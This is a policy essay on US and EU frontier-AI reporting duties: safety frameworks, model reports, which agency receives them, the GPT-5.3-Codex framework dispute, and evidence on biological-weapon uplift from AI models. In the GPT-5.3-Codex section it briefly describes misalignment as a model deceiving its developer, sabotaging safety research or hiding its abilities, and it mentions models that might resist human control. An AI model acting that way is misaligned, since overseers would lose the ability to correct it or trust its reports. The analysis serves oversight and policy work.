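The one earlier federal reporting duty, in Executive Order 14110, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry and collect information for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to require the following from companies that were developing the largest models or intended to:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
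- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and the measures the company had taken in response.

Until NIST issued guidance on testing, the third item covered the results of any tests the company had already run for a list of dangers. The first danger listed was that a model could make it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. A company that had run no such tests had nothing to report under this item, which is a weakness of any rule that covers only existing results.

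The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed. This was a useful cross-check, because a government that knows who has large clusters can notice when an expected report does not arrive.

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the act to compel the first reports. In September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, proposed a permanent rule. Every quarter, companies would notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any computing cluster above the cluster threshold, that was under way or planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to meet the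 thresholds. The proposal dropped the lower threshold for biological models.

Critics doubted that the Defense Production Act allowed these reporting requirements. The act lets the government collect information needed to administer it, and BIS had long used that power to survey defence suppliers. The bureau argued that the military would depend on AI and so had to know whether the industry could supply safe and reliable models. Opponents replied that a permanent quarterly duty to report safety tests of commercial products was regulation, not a survey. The Supreme Court had also weakened the bureau's position in June 2024 by ruling in *Loper Bright* that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. No court decided the question before President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, and BIS never finalized the rule.

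A statutory duty would avoid the legal doubt, and a new president could not revoke it on taking office. LawAI, a legal research institute, makes a similar case for legislation. It objects to officials using improvised, legally doubtful powers that were not designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process.

### Which office should receive the reports

Within the Commerce Department, developers could report to an office with legal powers, an office with AI testers, or a new office that has no staff or budget yet.

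| Office | Powers | Money and staff | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Subpoenas, investigators and fines under export law | Several hundred staff; about $191 million in 2024 | Chips, pathogens and laboratory equipment; little AI testing |
| CAISI today | None to compel a developer | $10 million to $15 million a year | Tests AI models |
| CAISI in the June draft | Receives incident reports, licenses verifiers | $100 million a year authorised for 2027–2029; pay above the federal scale | Would build on the present team |
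| Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act | Receives reports, writes rules, licenses verifiers | Registration fees only; no special hiring power | Would have to recruit |

BIS has the best enforcement record, and its work on pathogen exports gives it some knowledge of biological weapons. But companies may be less frank with an agency that can restrict their sales. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The administration abandoned that rule in May, but a developer could reasonably fear that a candid report about a model's dangerous abilities would bring it back.

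CAISI's staff can read a biology evaluation and ask sensible follow-up questions, but they cannot make a company answer. A question-and-answer sheet from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) on the June draft puts the center's appropriation at $15 million, somewhat more than the Associated Press reported. At $300,000 a person, even that would pay for only 50 people and leave nothing for computing.

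The June draft would have established CAISI in law, given it far more money, and let it charge fees to large developers and verifiers, according to the summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act dropped these provisions and gave most of the work to the new Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the position in a single line among the definitions. The bill authorises no budget and never mentions CAISI. Yet within 180 days the Under Secretary would have to write rules for safety frameworks and for verifiers, and set up confidential channels for reports. The post predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office", which is hard to dispute given the July text.

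The commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, although the department's other under secretaries need one. The Constitution probably allows this for an official who works under the secretary, and skipping the vote would fill the post faster. But senators could not question the appointee about independence from the industry at a confirmation hearing. MeriTalk, a trade news site, reported that an earlier Senate bill, from December 2024, proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the same department, led by an under secretary whom the White House would nominate. The bill's text also gave that office a role in overseeing advanced chips and cloud computing, which would have helped it check developers' claims about their training compute.

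Another Obernolte bill, which the House Science Committee advanced in June, would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) gives the department three months to appoint a qualified director. This separate bill may be why the FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, but if both bills passed as they stand, the office holding the reports would not be the one employing the people best able to understand them.

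Other proposals would use agencies outside Commerce. Senators have discussed putting the Federal Trade Commission in charge of disclosure. It has lawyers experienced in pursuing false statements but no laboratory. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would use the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories can handle classified weapons work, though the department has little experience regulating software companies.

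The most workable arrangement would probably use both Commerce offices. The Senate-confirmed Under Secretary would hold the legal powers and receive the filings, and CAISI would evaluate the technical evidence, with a right to see every unredacted report. The June draft would authorise $100 million a year, enough to pay for about 200 specialists at $300,000 each and leave $40 million for computing and secure facilities. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, since an authorisation only sets what it may spend.

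## Setting the contents of the safety framework and the model report

Whichever office receives the filings will spend much of its time on two documents, the safety framework and the model report. A developer writes the framework before it knows how its next model will turn out, so it can decide how to respond to a bad result before anyone is impatient to launch. If a model report later shows that a model broke into three of ten practice networks, readers need the framework to learn whether the company considered three acceptable before it saw the result.

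### The safety framework, topic by topic

SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover, and the later American texts copy most of them. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, gives the full list. The first topic is how the company uses national and international standards and industry best practice, a requirement that is easy to satisfy while few such standards exist.

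The thresholds matter most. A threshold is the level of ability at which a company starts to treat a model as a possible source of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 allows several tiers. "Significant cyber capability" is too vague to work well as a threshold, because two honest testers could disagree about whether the same results met it. A better threshold specifies the task, the help the model gets and the success rate. SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds, so a company can choose a level that no model will reach for years.

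The framework then has to explain how the company determines whether a model has reached a threshold, including at what points in training it tests the model, whether it switches off the model's refusals during tests, and what it does when the results are unclear. Next, the framework has to describe the safeguards for a model that has reached a threshold, such as filters on its answers or limits on who may use it.

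SB 53 also covers the decision to release a model or to use it extensively inside the company. The useful details are who decides, what evidence that person must see first, and whether the chief executive can overrule a safety team that objects. A framework can also specify when the company brings in outside testers to assess the risks and safeguards, how long they get with the model, and whether they may publish what they find.

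A good entry on the security of model weights names the kind of thief the company expects to stop. A company can admit that it can keep out a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service without revealing how its defences work. The entry on incident response covers who is alerted at night and who has the authority to shut a model down. Internal governance is the topic most prone to filler, since any large company can describe a committee. Readers learn more from the title of the executive responsible for the framework and an explanation of how an engineer can object to a decision.

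The company must review its framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with its reasons, within 30 days of the change. The FRONTIER Act also allows 30 days for the reasons, which is too long. A company could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 2 March and wait until 31 March to give its reasons. Congress could close this gap by requiring a company to publish a change and its reasons before relying on it.

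### The model report

Under SB 53, every frontier developer's model report must give a website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. A company can put all of this in the system card it would have published anyway.

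Stating a model's intended uses and restrictions lets readers check whether the company tested it under similar conditions. If a company sells a model as an agent that runs for days on a customer's network, a test that stopped the model after ten minutes provides little information about the product.

The risk entries can range from informative to worthless. Suppose Corvid Labs, the invented company from the discussion of thresholds, releases a model called Tern 2. An empty entry on cyberattack ability might read:

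> We evaluated Tern 2 for cyber risk with leading benchmarks and expert review. Performance was within acceptable limits, and we have put appropriate safeguards in place.

A useful entry takes only a little more space:

> A model crosses our threshold if it takes over a defended company network, without human help, in at least 20% of attempts. We built three practice networks of about 40 machines each, with working intrusion alarms, and made ten attempts on each. An outside security firm designed one network and ran the ten attempts on it. We switched off the model's refusals and stopped each attempt after 50 million tokens. One of the 30 attempts succeeded; our previous model failed all 30. Longer attempts got further, and we did not test beyond the limit. We released the model without extra restrictions and will repeat the test within three months at five times the limit.

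The second entry gives readers enough information to disagree with Corvid. A critic could point out that a well-funded attacker would pay for more than 50 million tokens, so Corvid should have run the longer test before the release.

The number of attempts also matters, because a company could describe a result as "below threshold" whether the evidence for it is strong or weak. If Tern 2's true success rate were 20%, exactly at the threshold, 30 independent attempts would produce at most one success only about 1% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that the model falls short of the threshold, at least on networks like these and within this limit. Ten failures in ten attempts would be much weaker evidence, because a model at the threshold would fail all ten about 11% of the time.

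The empty entry might well satisfy SB 53, which requires only "summaries". The FRONTIER Act requires information on "each assessment" and its results, which is harder to satisfy with two sentences. But a later paragraph of the bill calls the same material "summaries", probably because the drafters left in a word from the state laws. If Congress wants entries like the second one, it should list the missing details in the bill: the threshold, the tasks, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards, the limits on the test and the decision that followed.

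### How the five texts differ

The most detailed rules of this kind are in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they meet the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

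| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | One year after enactment | August 2025, for signatories |
| Who sets the rules in the framework | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, above official minimums | Developer, within detailed measures |
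| What the framework covers | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | How it "handles" the same ten, "in detail" | Close to California | How it "carries out" nine topics | Measurable risk tiers, safeguards, forecasts of when models will reach the next tier |
| Decisions on internal use | Extensive use | Extensive use | Included | Any use | Risk management throughout the model's life |
| Test results in the model report | Summaries, from large developers | Summaries, from large developers | Close to California | Each assessment and its results | Methods, scores, samples and reasons for going ahead |
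| Outside testers | Report their role | Report their role | Report their role | Report their role | Required in most cases |
| Main reader of the model report | Public | Public | Public | Public | EU AI Office |

The Illinois law adds little to the contents of the two documents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as substantially modelled on the other two state laws. Its main new requirement is an independent audit of whether a company follows its framework. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the act. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, says the framework duty also starts then.

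The verbs in the third row could matter in court. A company can describe how it "approaches" outside assessment by explaining that it prefers to rely on its own staff. That answer fits badly with the FRONTIER Act, because a company cannot explain how it "carries out" something it doesn't do. The phrase "in detail" in New York's text (New York State Senate, 2026) gives officials an argument against a framework that only lists the topics.

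The July version of the FRONTIER Act lists nine topics for a company's safety framework, but has no separate item on applying mitigations, the measures that reduce a risk. The Future of Privacy Forum described the June draft's framework as covering both thresholds and mitigations, and another item in the July bill refers to the review of "such mitigation", as if an earlier item had introduced it. Read literally, the bill would let a company cover all nine topics without saying what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The omission looks like a drafting slip, and adding one line would fix it.

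The FRONTIER Act requires all frontier developers to report risk assessments made under a safety framework, while the state laws require only large developers to report their risk assessments. But the Act requires only large developers to have a framework, so a smaller company without one could leave a worrying test out of its report.

The rules on false statements differ too. A developer breaks SB 53 if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk anywhere, including in a press release, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. The FRONTIER Act bans only statements in the model report that the developer knows to be inaccurate or misleading, so the ban would not cover a false claim in the safety framework.

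The European model report is much more detailed than any of the American ones. The company must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. For each relevant test, it must describe the tasks, the scoring and its efforts to draw out the model's abilities, and attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection means the company can't pick the most reassuring samples, and a specialist can use them to see whether a low score came from a weak model or a badly designed task.

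The EU's AI Office normally receives this report by the time the model goes on the market. The public may see much less, because the code requires a published summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. American drafters could copy the contents of the European report without copying its rules on who sees it. The code also requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation of people, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The American definitions of catastrophic risk don't mention manipulation.

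H.R. 8094, another House bill, instead covers a model's training data and general performance. A report on these would help an author find out whether a company used her books, or help a hospital choose between two models. It would reveal little about catastrophic risk, because a company could disclose its data sources and its scores on standard exams without testing the model on a cyberattack. This kind of report would overlap with one on catastrophic risk mainly where a company removes dangerous material, such as papers on making viruses more transmissible, from the training data. Even then, readers need a test of the finished model to know whether the removal worked.

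### Self-written rules or official minimums

Under the state laws, a large developer writes its own rules, publishes them and has to follow them. The FRONTIER Act would add official requirements. According to the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary must issue rules for the frameworks within 180 days of enactment. These rules are "minimum requirements" and must address every topic on the bill's list. The Under Secretary would review them at least once a year. Companies must publish their frameworks a year after enactment, which leaves them about six months to adapt to the rules. If the Under Secretary misses the deadline, companies would still have to publish on schedule, and the federal system would then work much like California's.

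The bill leaves open how far these minimums could go. Officials could regulate only the form of thresholds, for example by requiring each one to name a task and a success rate, or they could try to set the success rate themselves. The sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), calls the rulemaking authority "narrow", which suggests the first reading, but the bill's provision on framework requirements contains no such limit. A company that disliked a numerical threshold would probably sue over whether the bill lets officials set one.

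The main argument for letting companies write their own rules is that nobody yet knows how to write good official ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, warns that severe-risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports depend on methods that do not yet exist. An official test of cyberattack ability from early 2025 would probably be too easy for today's models. Companies required to keep running it would spend staff time on a test that no longer separated dangerous models from harmless ones. When companies write their own rules, they try different methods and can copy whatever works for others.

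Self-written rules also take little work to comply with. A company that has published a framework for years has already done most of it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* advises developers to check whether they can build on their existing governance and documentation.

New York's legislature first passed a more demanding version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law. Her objection is a good one against a vague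 official standard, but it doesn't apply to a minimum that tells companies exactly what to write down.

The amended act also takes a middle course by letting a new office in the state's financial regulator add reporting and publication requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. Officials can then ask for missing information without first deciding how safe a model has to be.

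The case for minimum requirements starts from how little a self-written framework has to contain. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, described what SB 53 requires as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", plus honesty about following it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten general principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. Johnston's complaint is harder to answer than this finding, because a transparency law will score poorly on principles it was not written to enforce.

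Self-written rules also reward vagueness. Suppose Corvid's framework includes the 20% threshold above and a promise to add extra safeguards before releasing any model that crosses it. Halden Software, the other invented company, promises only to "apply safeguards appropriate to the level of risk". Both must comply with their own frameworks. If a Corvid model scores 25% and the company releases it without extra safeguards, anyone can see the violation. If Halden released the same model, a prosecutor would have to prove that its safeguards were not "appropriate". Corvid therefore has a reason to make its own framework as vague as Halden's. An official minimum that required both companies to name a threshold would remove Halden's advantage.

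Official minimums are risky because companies tend to do no more than the minimum. Corvid might drop a useful test once it learns that the government doesn't require it. Even so, a vague framework seems worse, because it contains nothing that an auditor or a court can check.

The best use of the FRONTIER Act's power would be to start by regulating what developers must specify. Officials could require them to define each threshold by a task and a success rate, state the condition that triggers each safeguard, and set a default for unclear results on each test. Officials could do this within 180 days without knowing how dangerous a 20% success rate is. They could set official threshold levels later, for risks where the government's own testers have enough experience to defend a number.

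### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over a rule that a developer wrote for itself arose about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework and thereby violating the California law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

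The framework calls for special safeguards against misalignment in models with high cyber risk. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving the developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI answered that the watchdog had misread the rule. In the model report for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability and therefore did not need the safeguards. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

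The Midas Project read the rule as requiring the safeguards for any model with a high cyber rating, while OpenAI read it as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to carry out a plan of its own. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

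Even on OpenAI's reading, there is a dispute over whether the model met the second condition, long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If the evidence was inconclusive, someone had to decide whether to treat the condition as met, and OpenAI decided in its own favour.

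SB 53 protects a developer accused of misleading the public if its statements were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for a developer accused of violating its own framework. OpenAI's sincere belief in its reading of its rule would therefore help it against a charge of misleading the public. That belief might not help against a charge of breaking the rule, and a court would have to decide what the rule meant.

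No such decision had come when Nolan reported on the dispute. The California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The company said it was confident it had complied.

The public evidence supports the criticism of OpenAI's timing more strongly than the claim that it broke the law. The company knew before the release that the model had a high cyber rating and that the safeguards depended on how it read one sentence in its framework. It could have amended the framework first and published its reason, but instead it explained its reading in the report released with the model. This does not prove that the model was unsafe or that the original rule had only one condition.

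A federal minimum standard for the form of safety policies would have prevented most of the argument. OpenAI could still have chosen its own policy, but it would have had to write something like this: "We apply the misalignment safeguards to any model with a high cyber rating, unless our tests show that it cannot work unaided for more than eight hours. If the tests are inconclusive, we apply them." The eight-hour limit is only an illustration, but with any specific limit, the Midas Project and the attorney general could have checked the test results against the rule.

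### How companies have changed their frameworks

In February 2026 Anthropic also made a larger change, dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause the training or release of a more dangerous model if its safeguards were not ready. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds a public plan of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of the company's models.

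Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That is a reasonable worry, and the new risk reports do give outsiders new information. But the pause was the part of the policy with the clearest consequence for the company. Readers of the new reports can learn that a risk has grown, but not necessarily what would make Anthropic stop.

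OpenAI had allowed for a similar retreat in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 and gave more attention to models that might resist human control. The two changes that loosened a commitment both cited competitors, and a company can't remove competitive pressure by improving its own framework. A federal minimum could help because it would bind the competitors too.

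In December 2025, Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties under SB 53, and kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. This is a sensible way to manage legal risk, but readers now have to check which promises appear in the document that California can enforce. Congress could require a developer's legal framework to list any public safety commitments it leaves out.

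Even if Anthropic's pause commitments had been in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, the law would not have prevented the company from changing them. It would have required the company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements might not have prevented the change either. Like the California and New York lists, the bill's list covers decisions to release a model and to use it internally, but none of the three requires a developer to say when it would stop training a model.

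## Reporting how far a model could help someone make a biological weapon

A safety framework's threshold for biological weapons is only as reliable as the tests used to apply it. Under the FRONTIER Act's weapons clause, only help that is not publicly available counts, so the tests have to measure what a model adds to a search engine and a good library. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the model than with the other means available to them.

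If developers had to report each assessment and its result, outsiders would learn which tests a company ran, whether the tested version of the model still refused dangerous requests, and how the company used the scores to reach a decision, without needing to see any dangerous answers. The evidence ranges from exams that a computer can mark in minutes to laboratory trials that take a summer, and the two have suggested quite different levels of danger.

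### Tests of knowledge and troubleshooting

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Its questions describe a problem in a virology laboratory and ask what went wrong or what to do next. They leave out explicitly hazardous material, but the skills they test could help a weapon-maker as well as a researcher. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. With five statements, someone who guesses at random will be right about one time in 32.

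Virologists answering questions in their own specialties got about 22% right, even though they could look things up. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, got about 44% right. The evaluation group METR (2026) notes that o3 did better than 94% of the experts.

A small change in a test's format can hide a result like this. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that OpenAI's report on o3 used an easier version of the test, with one correct answer per question. On that version o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1, so readers saw no progress. When SecureBio later gave both models the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI probably did not intend to mislead anyone, because SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format when OpenAI wrote the report. But readers could not have known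 that the choice of format mattered.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, handles a similar change better. Reflection used only the 107 of the 279 questions that need no images, and warned readers not to treat the score as a result on the full test. It also reported the experts' accuracy on the same subset, 21.1%.

Specialists write the exam questions in technical language, and a novice might not know enough to ask them. The exam also doesn't test whether the person could carry out the advice. It was most useful as reassurance when models scored below experts, because a model that did worse than an expert was unlikely to replace one. Models now beat the experts, and a high score doesn't show how much a model would help a novice, so developers need other evidence.

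### Experts probing the model

Companies also ask specialists to work with a model and judge how much it helps. Anthropic describes such a panel in its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos is the same underlying model as the publicly available Claude Fable, but it has fewer safeguards and only approved organisations can use it. The panel generally used an earlier version with its safeguards removed. The experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could offer).

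The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4. The chemists' wide disagreement suggests that the score depends heavily on who is asking and what they ask for. Anthropic printed each expert's rating, which is useful because an average would have hidden this disagreement.

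The reviewers' comments are more informative than the scores. The model's plans tended to be optimistic, and some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught these errors more often, while others carried them forward. This suggests that trained people would gain more from the model than novices would.

Anthropic also ran an exercise with a beneficial aim. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

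But every team had the model, so the exercise measured only the participants' opinion of the uplift. Anthropic's November report on Mythos 5.2 has the same weakness. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its finding that 13 of 16 participants in one scenario thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. These estimates may well be right, but nobody tested them against a group working without the model.

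### Novices with and without a model

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled trial of 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of problems solvable at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

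Experts working without AI also had scores on four of the problem sets, and the novices with models outscored them on three. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The trial has weaknesses. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without the models. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few participants found some of the questions online. Still, these flaws alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

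The largest laboratory trial gave a much less dramatic result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) brought 153 novices to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The others had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff gave them goals but no instructions.

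Before the trial began, the team chose completion of the three core tasks as its main measure. Four of the 77 people with models completed the tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Other measures favoured the models somewhat. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

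Both trials used models of roughly the same generation, so better models cannot explain the difference. The computer trial probably showed a larger benefit because it tested answering written questions, which models do best. Growing cells takes manual skill and a trained eye, and both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource. On a task that required detailed design work, the models often made errors that novices could not recognise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, draws the same contrast between digital and physical work. It also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

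The participants' opinions were a poor guide to the results. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that the models would have helped. This is a good reason to discount the statements in Anthropic's exercises that a task would have been "impossible" without the model.

The laboratory trial was also less informative than its size suggests, because so few people finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Outsiders also overestimated the success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.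 According to Hong and colleagues, the survey forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them.

### What a small trial can show

According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier trials of this kind were often much smaller, with eight to ten participants. Suppose Corvid Labs, the invented company from earlier, runs a laboratory trial of its model Tern 2 with 20 novices in each group. Eight succeed with the model and four succeed without it, so the model appears to double the success rate.

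To see how much chance could have contributed, take the success rates in the two groups, p and q, with n people in each. The usual approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

(p − q) ± 1.96 × √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n]

With rates of 40% and 20%, the interval depends only on the number of people:

| People in each group | Succeed with the model | Succeed without it | Difference | 95% interval |
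|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 4 | 20 points | −8 to +48 points |
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 20 points | +11 to +29 points |

After the small trial, Corvid could truthfully announce either that Tern 2 doubled novices' success rate or that the trial found no statistically significant uplift, because the interval includes zero. The second statement sounds reassuring even though the data are compatible with a rise of 48 points.

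A trial with 20 people in each group would miss a real rise in the success rate from 20% to 40% more than two thirds of the time. So a company that wants to report "no significant uplift" can usually get that result by recruiting few people. If a disclosure rule accepted that phrase without the numbers behind it, companies would have an incentive to run small trials.

The rule should therefore require companies to report the number of people and successes in each group, along with the interval. Interpreting the result also depends on how much uplift the company would have counted as too much. If Corvid had set its threshold at a rise of ten points, the large trial would show that Tern 2 had crossed it, since the whole interval is above ten. The small trial would not settle whether it had. Showing that a model is below the threshold also takes a large trial. If Tern 2 gave no help and both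 groups succeeded 20% of the time, Corvid would need about 125 people in each group to bring the top of the interval down to ten points.

Thresholds also have to specify whether the rise is measured as a ratio or in percentage points, because otherwise a company could choose whichever sounded better. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, run by the non-profit Active Site, the interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates reached 2.62, so the model could still more than double success. But the same counts make a rise of more than about seven percentage points unlikely, because hardly anyone in either group succeeded.

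The company should also choose its analysis before it sees the data. In the Active Site trial, 69% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of people without them, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference met the standard. The team had registered its main measure in advance and reported both versions. A developer that wasn't required to do the same could report only the version it preferred.

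### From test results to a decision

Companies compare this evidence with thresholds in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which quantify the likelihood or severity of harm. The three largest American developers mainly use capability thresholds for biology, since nobody has a reliable way to calculate the probability of an attack.

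Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 and the higher CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

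Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 met CB-1. The company treated the model as if it met CB-1 and applied filters that check requests in real time, limits on who can bypass those filters, and protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic believes these measures make the catastrophic risk low but not negligible.

On CB-2 it concluded that the model fell short, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that take considerable expertise to catch. It still restricted access to advanced biology, as it had for the previous model. So it treated uncertainty as crossing the lower threshold but not the higher one, though it applied extra safeguards in both cases. That seems reasonable, but outsiders can't easily tell what evidence would have changed its formal answer on CB-2.

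Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher score would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. Anyone comparing two models needs to know whether Anthropic judged both by the same threshold.

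OpenAI uses levels called High and Critical. According to Fortune (2025), High means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, as its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. Notebookcheck reports that the model stayed at High in biology and chemistry.

Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, explains how each level leads to recommended security measures and limits on release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers biological weapons together with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro, now an older model, had not reached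 the critical capability level.

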